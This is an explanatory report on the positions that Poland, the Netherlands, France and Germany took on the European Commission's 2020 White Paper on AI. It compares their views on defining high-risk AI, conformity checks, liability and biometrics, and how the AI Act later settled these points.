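# What EU member state governments said about the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI

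## The White Paper and how governments could answer it

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, set out how the Commission, the executive body of the European Union, might fund and regulate AI. A white paper has no legal force. The Commission uses one to try out ideas before it drafts a law, and in April 2021 it followed this one with the proposal for what is now the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Commission writes the proposal, but ministers of the member states, meeting in the Council, must then agree on the text with the European Parliament, so a government that disliked an idea in 2020 had good reason to say so before the Commission drafted the law. Poland, the Netherlands, France and Germany responded in papers of their own, and fourteen governments also wrote one together.

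### Money and coordination

The Commission divided its plans into two halves and called the one about funding and cooperation an "ecosystem of excellence". This half responded to a worry that Europe was investing too little in AI. According to figures the Commission took from the consultancy McKinsey, Europe invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wanted public and private investment in the EU to exceed €20 billion a year over the following decade.

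The White Paper listed six actions to that end. The Commission and the member states would revise the Coordinated Plan on AI, a 2018 programme of some 70 joint measures, by the end of 2020. The Commission would help create research and testing centres, and would support networks of universities offering master's programmes in AI. Each member state would have at least one innovation hub (a support centre for smaller firms) highly specialised in AI, and a €100 million pilot fund would buy stakes in young companies. The remaining two actions were a partnership with industry on AI, data and robotics, and a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems, with priority for healthcare, rural administrations and public service operators.

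### The case for a law

The legal half was the "ecosystem of trust". EU rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already applied to AI in 2020, but the European Commission argued that they suited it poorly. When nobody can see how a system reached a decision, a breach of the law is hard to prove. General product safety law covered goods but not services, and it dealt mainly with products as they reached the market, whereas software keeps changing after that.

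The Commission also feared a patchwork of national schemes. Denmark had just launched a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", Malta had a voluntary certification system, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. The Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed". The White Paper did not cover military AI.

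### The sector-and-use test

Binding requirements would apply only to high-risk AI, so the definition of high risk would determine which applications they covered. The European Commission proposed a test with two conditions, and an application had to meet both.

The first test is the application's sector. The law would contain a closed list of sectors in which significant risks are likely, given what people typically do there. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, migration, border control, the courts, social security and employment services. It would review the list from time to time. An application in an unlisted sector would normally not count as high-risk, whatever it did.

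If an application is in a listed sector, the next question is whether its use is risky. The Commission suggested judging this by the effect on the people concerned. A use might count as risky if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the rights of a person or a company, could cause injury, death or serious damage, or has consequences that those affected cannot reasonably avoid.

The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare may well be a listed sector, but a fault in the scheduling software will not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation. The system therefore meets the sector condition but not the use condition. Software that decides claims for social security benefits would meet both conditions, because social security was one of the Commission's examples and refusing a claim has legal effects.

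The Commission would treat some uses of AI as high-risk in any sector. These were recruitment and other situations that affect workers' rights, remote biometric identification, and other intrusive surveillance technologies. Remote biometric identification means identifying several people at a distance in a public space by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. The Commission added that it could consider "further specific applications affecting consumer rights", but gave no examples.

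The test is appealing because it is predictable. A company can read the list of sectors and see whether it needs to look any further. But harm is not confined to the listed sectors, and the test misses a dangerous use elsewhere unless someone has foreseen it and written an exception. The White Paper more or less concedes this by making an exception for hiring, since employers in every sector recruit.

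### Requirements, checks and the voluntary label

For high-risk AI the European Commission envisaged six kinds of requirement:

- **Training data.** Developers would use data broad enough to cover the situations in which a system could become dangerous, and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination. Privacy rules would apply throughout.
- **Records.** They would document how they chose the data and how they built, trained and tested the system. In some justified cases they would have to keep the data sets themselves.
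- **Information.** Buyers and users would learn what the system is for, where its limits lie and how accurate it should be. Citizens would learn that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- **Robustness and accuracy.** Results would have to be reproducible, and the system would have to cope with errors and withstand attempts to manipulate it.
- **Human oversight.** The degree would vary with the use, from human approval before any decision takes effect to a stop button in a driverless car.
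- **Special rules for particular applications**, above all remote biometric identification. The Commission announced a European debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify its use in public places.

Each duty would fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk, which might be the developer or the organisation that uses the system. Companies based outside the EU would also have to comply if they offered AI products or services in the EU.

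The Commission wanted each high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment before it reached the market, to check that it complied with the requirements. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could extend to the algorithms and the training data. Many products on the EU market already go through such a check, and for them the AI requirements would become part of it. For other products, the EU might have to create new procedures, and member states could designate the bodies to run them. The Commission noted that a system that goes on learning may need repeated assessments, and that an advance check is a poor way to verify a duty to inform people. National authorities would therefore also monitor systems already in use.

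AI outside the high-risk class would face no new obligations. Its makers could earn a voluntary label by meeting either the requirements for high-risk AI or a similar set written for the label. Once a company used the label, the requirements would bind it. The scheme had two classes of AI, high-risk and everything else, and Germany was among the governments that would ask for more classes.

### Credit scoring as a test case

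A credit-scoring system uses data such as income and payment history to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend. Credit scoring is a good test case because the White Paper does not make clear how to treat it.

Credit scoring would easily meet the use condition, because a refused mortgage can significantly affect a person's life and an applicant can hardly avoid being scored. But banking is not among the sectors that the European Commission named, so on those examples alone credit scoring fails the sector condition. The Commission introduced its sectors with the words "for instance", so the eventual law could have listed finance too. The open-ended remark about consumer rights offered another possible basis for treating credit scoring as high-risk. The Commission also seems to have already thought of credit decisions as high-risk. The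 White Paper illustrates human oversight, a requirement meant only for high-risk AI, with an AI system that rejects a credit card application, and says that a human must be able to review the rejection afterwards. Under the test as written, however, such a system would count as high-risk only if finance were added to the list or a further exception were made.

The AI Act removes the doubt by listing the use itself. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page gives granting loans as an example of high risk. Under the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, a system is high-risk if it scores a person's creditworthiness to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, or if a credit agency runs it to supply scores to others, such as lenders or landlords. The guidance leaves out systems that only value collateral, tailor marketing or monitor a bank's exposure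 after it has granted the credit, as long as they play no part in judging whether a person is creditworthy.

### The consultation

The consultation opened on the day the White Paper appeared. The European Commission first asked for comments by 19 May 2020. By April the deadline had moved to 31 May, according to Wahl (2020) in *Commission: White Paper on AI*. It was later extended to 14 June, according to *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper*, a paper from the IIEA, a Dublin think tank. The results page for the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also gives 14 June as the final date. An online survey covered measures to support AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability (who pays when an AI system causes damage).

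In the memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission counted 1,215 replies, 73 of them (about 6%) from public authorities. These can include cities and agencies as well as ministries. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, gives more than 1,250 contributions, probably because that figure includes papers sent without a survey form.

According to the Commission's figures in Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*, 42% of respondents asked for a new regulatory framework, 33% thought that changes to existing law could fill the gaps, and only 3% found current legislation sufficient. Three quarters wanted some change to the law, but respondents were much more divided on its scope, with 42.5% wanting to limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk AI and 30.6% doubting that such a limit was right. Respondents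 chose to take part and were not a representative sample of Europeans, and each reply counted equally, whether it came from a ministry or a student.

### Routes open to a government

The Commission explicitly invited member states to respond. A government could fill in the survey, which put its answers into the statistics but limited it to the Commission's questions. It had more room in a national paper, where it could reject the premise of a question, explain its reasons or suggest a different test for high-risk AI. The Commission would normally publish the responses, though a respondent could ask for confidentiality.

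In several member states, the government also presents its view of a Commission document to the national parliament, which can question or change that view before ministers defend it in Brussels. Such a position takes longer to prepare and is harder to drop later, so it is better evidence of what a government meant to stand by than a multiple-choice answer in a survey.

Governments could also submit joint texts, often as a non-paper, which is an informal text that puts a view to the EU institutions without making a formal proposal. A joint text shows the Commission how much support an idea might have in the Council, but each signatory has to leave out anything the others won't sign. The joint paper of the fourteen became public in October 2020, almost four months after the survey closed and six months before the Commission's proposal, so it could still influence the proposal. That same month,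 national leaders, meeting as the European Council, asked the Commission for a "clear, objective definition" of high-risk AI, as the Council of the EU records.

### The layout of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. It prohibits some practices outright, a category that the White Paper's scheme did not include. The European Commission counts nine prohibitions, including those on social scoring and, with limited exceptions, the police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public. Eight took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, on 2 December 2026. High-risk AI is subject to duties on data, records, information, human oversight and accuracy that closely resemble those listed in the White Paper. This class covers both specified uses, such as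 credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Its rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after technical standards and national authorities had fallen behind schedule, and the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the specified uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products. Transparency duties have applied since August 2026 and require, among other things, that people know when they are talking to a chatbot and that deepfakes are labelled. Other AI systems face no specific rules of this kind, but the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which have roughly the same role as the voluntary label proposed in the White Paper. General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which the White Paper did not treat separately, have had their own rules since August 2025.

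## Three national replies: Poland, the Netherlands and France

Poland, the Netherlands and France all signed the joint paper of October 2020. Months earlier, the Polish and Dutch governments had each worked out a detailed position. They disagreed on some basic points, including whether the sector-and-use test was a good one. France's position is harder to establish.

### Poland: support, with objections

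Poland's *Stanowisko Rządu* (2020), or "Position of the Government", is 32 pages long. A government committee on European affairs adopted it on 27 April 2020, seven weeks before the consultation closed. The Ministry of Digital Affairs led the work, with contributions from eleven other ministries and the prime minister's office, which probably explains why the topics range from farming to GPS interference.

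The Polish government supported the Commission's initiative and agreed that a lack of trust was holding AI back. But it objected to the Commission's warning that national measures could threaten legal certainty, weaken citizens' trust and hold back European industry. Poland disagreed as long as governments coordinated these measures within the EU under the Coordinated Plan, on which it had based its own AI strategy. Later in the same document, it called the need for uniform rules across the EU obvious. It seems to have been defending national programmes and strategies rather than separate national AI laws, and perhaps its freedom to act before the EU did.

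Poland also firmly opposed a single flagship research centre, which the White Paper had presented as a way to bring Europe's scattered AI research up to world level. It wanted a flagship network instead, with centres in various member states. It argued that past EU funding had been uneven, so smaller centres, especially in Central and Eastern Europe, had never had the chance to grow. For the same reason, it objected to building the planned university network around "leading" institutions, most of which were elsewhere in the EU. But Włodzisław Duch, a past president of the European Neural Networks Society whom the government had consulted, agreed with the Commission that Europe needed a flagship centre. The government printed his opinion and added a footnote rejecting it.

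The Commission was considering making social and environmental well-being a key principle of the revised Coordinated Plan. Poland was in favour, but said this principle should not rank above human dignity, which it called the supreme value of European political systems and societies. It made no concrete demand based on this ranking, and it is hard to say which measure in the plan it would have changed. Dignity has a more practical role in the government's comments on biometric identification, where it is one of the rights that legal and technical safeguards would have to protect.

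### Poland on high-risk AI and liability

Poland wanted the EU to put investment first and to regulate only where necessary. It preferred encouraging voluntary checks to requiring certification. The first EU legislation it asked for was on regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where a company can try out new technology under a regulator's supervision before it has to meet every rule. Developers would be able to test any AI model in isolation before its conformity assessment. The government argued that if Europe left such experiments to others, it could eventually lose the ability to build high-risk AI.

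The Polish government accepted the Commission's test unchanged, under which an AI application is high-risk if both its sector and its use meet the criteria for high risk. It also agreed that some uses are high-risk in any sector. It listed recruitment, biometric identification and military purposes as the Commission's examples of such uses, although the White Paper did not cover military AI. Poland wanted to add the justice system and advanced forms of education that use AI. The Commission had already named the courts as a possible high-risk sector, so this addition would have made AI in the courts high-risk regardless of how it was used. Poland also wanted the list of sectors to include critical parts of telecommunications and computer networks, because AI systems can interact there with other AI systems and connected devices.

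Poland asked for more human oversight than the Commission did. The White Paper proposed requiring it only for high-risk AI, whereas Poland thought it should be a guiding rule for all trustworthy AI, from design to the end of a system's life. This is a little surprising, since Poland otherwise wanted so few rules. Poland did not explain whether it meant a legal duty or an ethical principle.

Poland accepted conformity assessment for some high-risk uses. Depending on the risk, this could mean testing, inspection or certification before large-scale deployment. The government worried that compulsory certification could lead to overregulation and stifle innovation. If the EU introduced certificates, Poland wanted each member state to recognise those issued in the others. It also wanted innovation hubs and testing centres to help small firms, and a procedure that protected trade secrets. Poland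 feared that companies from outside the EU would all apply in one convenient member state, much as companies seek out tax havens. To prevent this, it proposed a common standard and procedure for the whole EU.

Poland welcomed the voluntary label as an EU quality mark for AI that is not high-risk. But it did not want companies to earn the label by meeting the high-risk requirements, because that would in practice subject low-risk AI to the same advance check it was supposed to avoid. It preferred to base the label on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the Commission had published in 2019.

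Liability was a priority for Poland, which wanted more legislation in this area. EU product liability rules covered physical products and consumers' claims against producers. The government saw gaps in the rules for software that is not part of a physical product and for AI supplied as a service. It suggested that operators of AI systems should be strictly liable to third parties, as energy companies are, meaning they would pay for damage whether or not they were at fault. Developers would be liable for dangerous products, and ordinary contract law would govern claims between the businesses involved.

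The Polish government thought the law could deal with the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions by shifting the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to show it had taken due care in the design. It also suggested studying strict liability as a model, and wanted the Commission to consult member states before proposing any law on the subject. Poland was reluctant to make companies prove in advance that their systems were safe, but more willing to make them pay if the systems caused harm.

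On remote biometric identification, Poland agreed that a European debate should come before any ban or conditions for its use. It supported the general idea of allowing the technology under conditions that were proportionate and served a justified public interest. It also considered it essential that people oversee the system and even verify its decisions.

### The Dutch 30-day procedure

The Dutch cabinet had to submit its draft reply to parliament before sending a final version to Brussels. Keijzer, Grapperhaus and colleagues (2020) explained the procedure in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, the letter that accompanied the draft on 20 April. The cabinet had agreed with the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, that the house would see draft replies to white papers and have 30 days to react. The cabinet would then consider the reaction, settle the final text and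 send it to the Commission. A Dutch government briefing gave both chambers of parliament a somewhat later deadline of 31 May.

The committee on economic affairs submitted written questions, which are recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). The questions came from the VVD, the prime minister's liberal party, from the Christian Democrats of the CDA, and from GroenLinks, a green opposition party. Ministers answered on 10 June. Their answers are in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), which has the cover page of a different file, on a member's paper about algorithms. On 12 June, two days before the consultation closed, Keijzer and colleagues sent parliament the final version, which ministers had confirmed would be the Dutch contribution.

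### The Dutch view of high-risk AI

The Dutch cabinet supported the risk-based approach in its reply, *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Kunstmatige intelligentie*. It argued that legal safeguards should depend on the risk a particular application poses. It wanted any new law to have a narrow and clearly defined scope, to add to existing law without duplicating it, and to respect the member states' powers over national security. But the cabinet was still unsure how the Commission would decide which sectors and uses were high-risk.

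The cabinet also wanted a "learning approach". Research, experiments and pilot projects would first establish whether and where AI was causing problems. Governments would then try to solve these with existing instruments, including existing law. If that was not enough, they would consider new rules, either for AI in general or for a specific application. The VVD asked whether this approach would delay the introduction of AI. Ministers replied that it would speed up the introduction, because people need to trust AI before they will use it.

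Taken literally, the Dutch cabinet's learning approach meant waiting for results before deciding whether to legislate at all, and ministers told the Tweede Kamer so. Yet they expected the Commission's follow-up early in 2021 and promised to keep asking it to give the proposal priority. The cabinet addressed this tension only by saying that the results should come quickly.

The sector-and-use test got a mixed reception. The cabinet liked the idea that an application would have to meet two conditions, because this would keep the law's scope specific. It had doubts about using sectors as one of them, for several reasons:

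- It is hard to draw the line between sectors, especially when an AI system passes through different stages of development and use, or when public bodies from several sectors work together.
- Similar applications could fall under very different rules because one is used in a listed sector and the other is not, even though both carry risks.
- Companies might choose how to categorise their systems in order to avoid the requirements.

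The cabinet held that the law should protect European values whatever the sector. It gave no example of how protection might differ between sectors, but a bank using software for credit scoring might not face the requirements that applied to a social security office using similar software.

Its provisional alternative was a set of general legal requirements for all high-risk applications, with extra requirements for particular sectors where necessary. This would make the rules for high-risk applications more consistent, but it does not provide a way to decide which applications are high-risk, which was the purpose of the Commission's test. Ministers told parliament that several departments were still working on this.

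### Rights, biometrics and checks in the Dutch reply

The Dutch government agreed with the Commission that AI could endanger fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination. It added that AI could also strengthen these rights, which could give companies in the European market a competitive advantage. It wanted the EU to act because national rules would fragment the market, would be a poor fit for a cross-border technology and might conflict with the free movement of data. On the need for EU action, the Dutch government was closer to the Commission than Poland was.

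The cabinet also saw gaps in the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, but a system that uses none can still affect people. Even where the GDPR applies, the cabinet thought it did not always fit the risks of AI.

The Dutch cabinet wanted developers to be allowed to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where necessary to prevent discrimination. Ministers gave the Tweede Kamer the example of a model that predicts salaries from job level and seniority. The model doesn't use sex as an input, but it can still put women at a disadvantage because they hold lower-level jobs on average. Similarly, a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Developers may need the sensitive data to find and correct such effects. Ministers acknowledged that this would require a legal exception with strict conditions.

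The Dutch cabinet agreed that biometric identification carried risks but first wanted to establish which applications were high-risk. It supported the Commission's call for a public debate and asked that the debate also cover the definition of biometric identification. GroenLinks asked why the cabinet seemed to think that some facial recognition was not high-risk. Ministers gave the example of unlocking a phone with one's face, which is optional and poses little risk to privacy or freedom. They wanted "high-risk" to apply to uses that are actually risky, not automatically to a technique. They said the same about deepfakes, which GroenLinks had also asked about.

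The principle is sensible, but the phone is a poor example because the White Paper was concerned with *remote* biometric identification, and a phone that checks its owner's face doesn't do that. Both the question and the answer left out the word "remote", which lends some support to the cabinet's request for a clear definition.

The Dutch cabinet saw some value in conformity assessment because it makes organisations consider the quality and effects of their AI in advance. But it preferred existing instruments to a new one, and suggested the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Organisations carry out that assessment themselves, whereas the Commission envisaged that outside bodies might test or certify high-risk systems. The cabinet wanted the Commission to examine the effects on innovation and the regulatory burden first, and mentioned self-regulation as another option. GroenLinks asked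 how self-regulation could be an option if the law had gaps. Ministers replied only that they still had to explore where it would be suitable.

The cabinet favoured voluntary labels for low-risk AI. It was more cautious than Poland about liability. It was willing to consider changes if practice showed they were needed, but it valued the technology-neutral wording of the existing product liability directive, which it thought flexible enough to cope with new developments.

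### What changed between April and June

The Dutch parliament got the cabinet to cover more topics but did not change the cabinet's position on the main ones. The passages on biometric identification and conformity assessment and the objections to using sectors are the same in the final reply as in the government's April draft.

The Dutch cabinet made three additions to its reply after requests from GroenLinks. The party worried that public bodies would adopt AI without a good reason, so the cabinet added that they should always consider beforehand whether using AI is proportionate to the purpose. It also added a section on international cooperation, encouraging the Commission to put forward proposals in bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and a paragraph on the long-term effects of AI on democracy, the rule of law, the labour market and the economy.

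Other requests had less effect. GroenLinks wanted the reply to stress the role of civil society and academics in European oversight of AI. Ministers agreed but left the section on governance unchanged. The party also suggested considering a ban on extremely high-risk applications. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they shared the party's thinking on the risk-based approach but did not mention bans, and the final reply proposes none.

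The cabinet also made smaller edits that the lower house's questions had not asked for. In April it had written that a lack of transparency in AI could affect fundamental rights, but in June it wrote that AI could affect them, which no longer implies that transparency would solve the problem. In the draft, the cabinet had mentioned the possible value of a new legal instrument only in connection with discrimination, and it now extended this to other fundamental rights. It also made clear that research under the learning approach could take place beforehand, and not only afterwards as in the draft. On labels, it specified that producers would label low-risk applications themselves, and added a reference to legal certainty and equality before the law.

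### France: investment before regulation

France's own reply to the White Paper, if it sent one, is hard to find. But Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, described the government's priorities to a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty on 22 October 2020, two weeks after the press reported the joint paper (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2020).

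O described regulation as the less important of two pillars of digital sovereignty. The more important was having European companies that could compete with American and Chinese ones. He argued that breaking up the giants would not help much, because the Americans and Chinese would still have the products and make the investments. Citing figures for 2017, he said annual investment in AI was $40 billion in the United States and €40 billion in China, while European companies invested no more than €4 billion.

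These numbers are much higher than the White Paper's for 2016. Dutch ministers had told their parliament in June that the Commission put American investment at around €20 billion a year and that there were no reliable figures for Asia. The estimates presumably count different things, so the tenfold gap O cited is better evidence of how the French government saw the problem than of the problem's exact size.

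He considered Europe's contest with American and Chinese companies lost for a long time in consumer AI that uses personal data, because those companies had databases that kept growing. But he thought France could still be among the best in the world in AI for industry, including health, transport, energy and cybersecurity. His main example was health, where France's hospital and health insurance databases were among the largest in the world and the government was building a platform to connect them for research and for new French companies.

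O did support strict rules for the largest online platforms. He told the Assemblée nationale that they had become essential infrastructure and should face regulation in advance, as water and telephone networks do. But he was discussing the planned Digital Services Act and the power of a few companies, so his remarks do not show what France wanted for high-risk AI.

Health, transport and energy were on his list of promising industries and also among the Commission's examples of high-risk sectors. Binding requirements could therefore have applied to the industries where he thought France had the best chance, which would have given France a reason to want a narrow definition of high risk. This is only an inference from the two lists, and France's signature on the joint paper is firmer evidence of what it wanted from the law.

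## Germany's statement: more risk levels and wider duties

Germany's federal government shared the Dutch cabinet's doubts about using sectors to identify high-risk AI, but it wanted bigger changes. In a 28-page statement on the White Paper, it asked for more than two risk levels and for several duties that the Commission had not proposed.

The statement is undated. Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020), published on 1 July and relying on a report by the news site Euractiv, describes its contents. The text was therefore circulating by the time Germany took over the Council presidency that week. It is unclear whether the government finished it before the consultation closed on 14 June.

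On funding, the government mostly agreed with the Commission. Like Poland, it wanted the planned flagship research centre to be a decentralised network. It also objected to a limit of one innovation hub per country, because a large country needs several to reach its smaller firms.

### Why two levels were too few

The Commission wanted new obligations only for high-risk AI. The German government doubted that existing law alone would be enough for everything below high risk, because the Commission itself had said that existing law did not cover some of the problems AI causes.

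Germany asked the Commission to work with the member states to develop a scheme for classifying AI systems by the severity and likelihood of possible harm. This included harm to life and health, assets, democratic processes, the environment, the climate, and people's participation in society and the economy. The scheme had to be practical for companies and authorities to apply, and the government wanted the Commission to consider exceptions for research. It also said that AI that could do no harm should face no specific control.

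The government did not say how many levels it wanted. In its statement, it did not adopt the five-level scheme that the Data Ethics Commission had proposed, although Stadt Duisburg's *Blickpunkt Brüssel* (2021), a city newsletter on EU affairs, attributes that scheme to Germany.

The government objected that the sector-and-use test would exclude some risky uses from the start, simply because they were outside the listed sectors. The Commission had tried to solve this with exceptions, such as one for recruitment. The government agreed that these uses deserved special attention, but it took the need for exceptions as a sign that the definition itself should be rethought and perhaps widened. It did not propose a new definition. The Duisburg newsletter is wrong here too when it reports that the government endorsed the test.

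The law would also need a definition of AI, and the government wanted one that covered as many applications as possible. It thought the definition by the Commission's expert group was a good start but not yet precise enough for a legal text.

Under the German scheme, credit scoring would probably have attracted some new duties whether or not finance was a listed sector. A wrong score can prevent someone from getting a mortgage, which affects both their assets and their economic participation. The government's introduction mentioned credit scoring as an example of AI that already affects many people, but the government did not assign it a risk level or set thresholds for severity or probability. Mortgage decisions might have been classed as high-risk and approvals of small instalment purchases one level lower, or both might have been in the same class.

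### Further duties and exceptions

The German government welcomed the Commission's list of requirements for high-risk AI and suggested adding a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and other incidents. It also asked the Commission to examine whether the law should set energy efficiency requirements and ban certain applications, which it did not name.

Germany was most insistent on IT security, and called a mandatory high standard indispensable for high-risk AI. AI systems often classify data by features that a person would not use, so attackers can exploit weaknesses that people find hard to spot. The government argued that conventional security methods were inadequate for models with millions of adjustable parameters. Developers would also have to protect their systems against attackers who try to extract data or feed in corrupt data.

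The government wanted some duties to be narrower or clearer. The Commission had suggested that training data should cover all scenarios relevant to avoiding danger. The government pointed out that people can only plan for risks they can recognise, and proposed limiting the duty to recognisable and realistic scenarios. It also noted that inspectors would not always need the training data, because they could sometimes check a system for bias by looking at its results. It asked in which cases developers would have to keep their data sets, and for how long.

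Germany supported a mandatory conformity assessment for high-risk AI before it reaches the market and again after any substantial change. Poland and the Netherlands had been more hesitant. Germany agreed with the Commission on reusing existing product checks. It also wanted the Commission to consider exceptions for research and for emergencies such as a pandemic, when a useful system may be needed quickly.

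Germany also supported the voluntary label for low-risk AI, but wanted it to expire unless the holder renewed it. Recognised bodies would award the label, national authorities would monitor its use, and misuse would carry enforceable sanctions. Companies, public authorities and associations could all earn it.

The government left open whether remote biometric identification should be allowed at all, writing that the debate about possible bans was still going on. It said lawmakers would have to set clear requirements before authorities or companies could use the technology. The government was also concerned about systems that consumers could run on their own phones. Data protection law restricts how people use such systems, but the government wanted the Commission to consider graded rules on selling them too.

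Germany sought special arrangements for the police and other security authorities. It argued that nearly all the AI they use would be high-risk, so a register and incident reporting would burden them more than others. It wanted one central body to keep the register for all of them, and suggested that this body might also certify their systems. This would protect sensitive information, but it would also give oversight of some of the most intrusive AI to a different body from the one that oversees everyone else.

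### What the AI Act adopted

The AI Act contains much of what Germany asked for, but other governments and the European Parliament made similar demands, so this does not prove that Germany was responsible.

| German request in 2020 | AI Act |
|---|---|
| More than two risk levels | Banned practices, high-risk AI, AI with transparency duties, and the rest |
| Grading by severity and probability of harm | Defines risk in these terms, but classifies AI mainly by listed uses and products |
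| A wider test than sector and use | No general two-part test; credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses |
| A broad definition of AI | Covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions |
| Register and incident reporting | An EU database and a duty to report serious incidents |
| Special arrangements for security authorities | A non-public part of the database for law enforcement, migration and border control |
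| Mandatory IT security | A cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI, including protection against corrupt training data |
| Prior conformity assessment | Required, but providers can carry it out themselves for most listed uses |
| A time-limited label with sanctions | No label; voluntary codes of conduct instead |

The register remained in place after the changes of 2026. Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that providers generally have to register a system in a high-risk area even if they believe it is exempt from the high-risk rules.

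### Liability: repair one directive, leave national law alone

The German government was much more cautious about liability. It agreed that victims of accidents involving AI should have the same protection as other victims, but it thought German law already provided this.

The German government wanted to revise parts of the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes producers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It wanted the directive to make clear that software is a product, whether or not it is part of a physical object. Services would stay outside the directive. The government was also willing to review the concept of placing a product on the market, because software updates can change a product after its sale. But it wanted to wait until it was clear what products that keep learning would look like before making rules for them.

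Anyone claiming compensation under the directive has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The government did not want to change this without evidence that claimants were having difficulties in practice. It argued that if the burden of proof shifted to producers, they could have to pay even though nobody had established that the product was defective. Yet it had suggested in its comments on the future AI law that the law could strengthen users' and consumers' rights through presumptions and rules on the burden of proof, and it did not explain how the two positions fit together.

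Poland wanted operators of AI to be strictly liable, but Germany opposed a general EU rule of this kind. It argued that the danger depends on the type of object, not on whether AI controls it. A car is dangerous whoever or whatever drives it, and German law already makes the keeper liable, including for automated cars. A separate rule for AI could put conventional and autonomous cars under different liability rules for decades. The government also doubted that a uniform rule would help the single market, because national rules already differed for older technologies without any known serious harm to innovation.

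The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 explicitly counts software as a product, as Germany had asked. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It goes further than Germany wanted on the burden of proof. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

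In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims under national law for damage caused by AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. This left national law unchanged, as Germany had wanted in 2020. But *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* describes the withdrawal as part of a wider campaign to reduce the regulatory burden on companies, so Germany's objections may not have played any part.

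The new Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who loses a mortgage because of a faulty credit score therefore has to rely on other law. The AI Liability Directive might have made such a claim easier to prove.

### Did Germany want stricter rules?

News reports in 2020 presented the statement as a call for tougher regulation. Global Government Forum wrote that Germany wanted to tighten both the high-risk category and the requirements. Justicia ran a similar headline, *Germany calls for tightened AI regulation at EU level* (2020), though its summary adds that Germany broadly agreed with the Commission. These reports are right about the additional risk levels and IT security. But Global Government Forum's examples of tightening also include Germany's questions about how long to keep data and when to require human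 supervision, which were requests for clarity.

Chivot (2020), in *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea*, was more critical, writing that Germany wanted the EU to abandon the Commission's proposal and apply tougher rules to all sectors, and even to AI that poses no significant risk. But the government had welcomed the general approach and asked the Commission to rethink one definition. She was right that Germany was considering obligations below the high-risk level, though the government had said that harmless AI should face no specific control.

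ASME's *Germany Calls for Tighter Rules Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that Germany wanted strict rules for every application. It quotes Chivot's objection that dating apps should not need the same scrutiny as credit scoring, a distinction that a graded scheme would allow. ASME also warns that AI without significant risk would have to pass a conformity assessment, but the German government supported mandatory assessment only for high-risk AI.

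Chivot's concern about costs is more convincing. The German government did not say what duties would apply at the middle levels, so nobody could tell whether they would be worth the expense. It did warn against overregulation and disproportionate burdens on small and medium-sized firms. It acknowledged that conformity assessments take time and money, and asked for support and online tools for smaller companies. It also wanted to protect trade secrets. It wanted the law to cover more AI than the Commission had proposed, but not to treat all of it strictly.

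### From foundation models to a delay

In November 2023, as negotiations on the AI Act neared their end, Germany, France and Italy wrote a joint paper on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish model cards, which describe what a model does and its limits. Governments would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce them later if violations continued.

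The three governments argued that the risks lie in the use of AI and not in the technology itself. Germany's 2020 statement had also judged risk by the context of use. But in 2020 Germany had wanted enforceable sanctions even for a voluntary label, and now it was prepared to start without any sanctions for the most powerful models. Qatar Tribune's *Germany’s Habeck urges sensible AI rules ahead of digital summit* reports that Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor, also wanted to prevent overly strict EU rules. The AI Act nevertheless includes binding rules for general-purpose models, with codes of practice as one way to comply.

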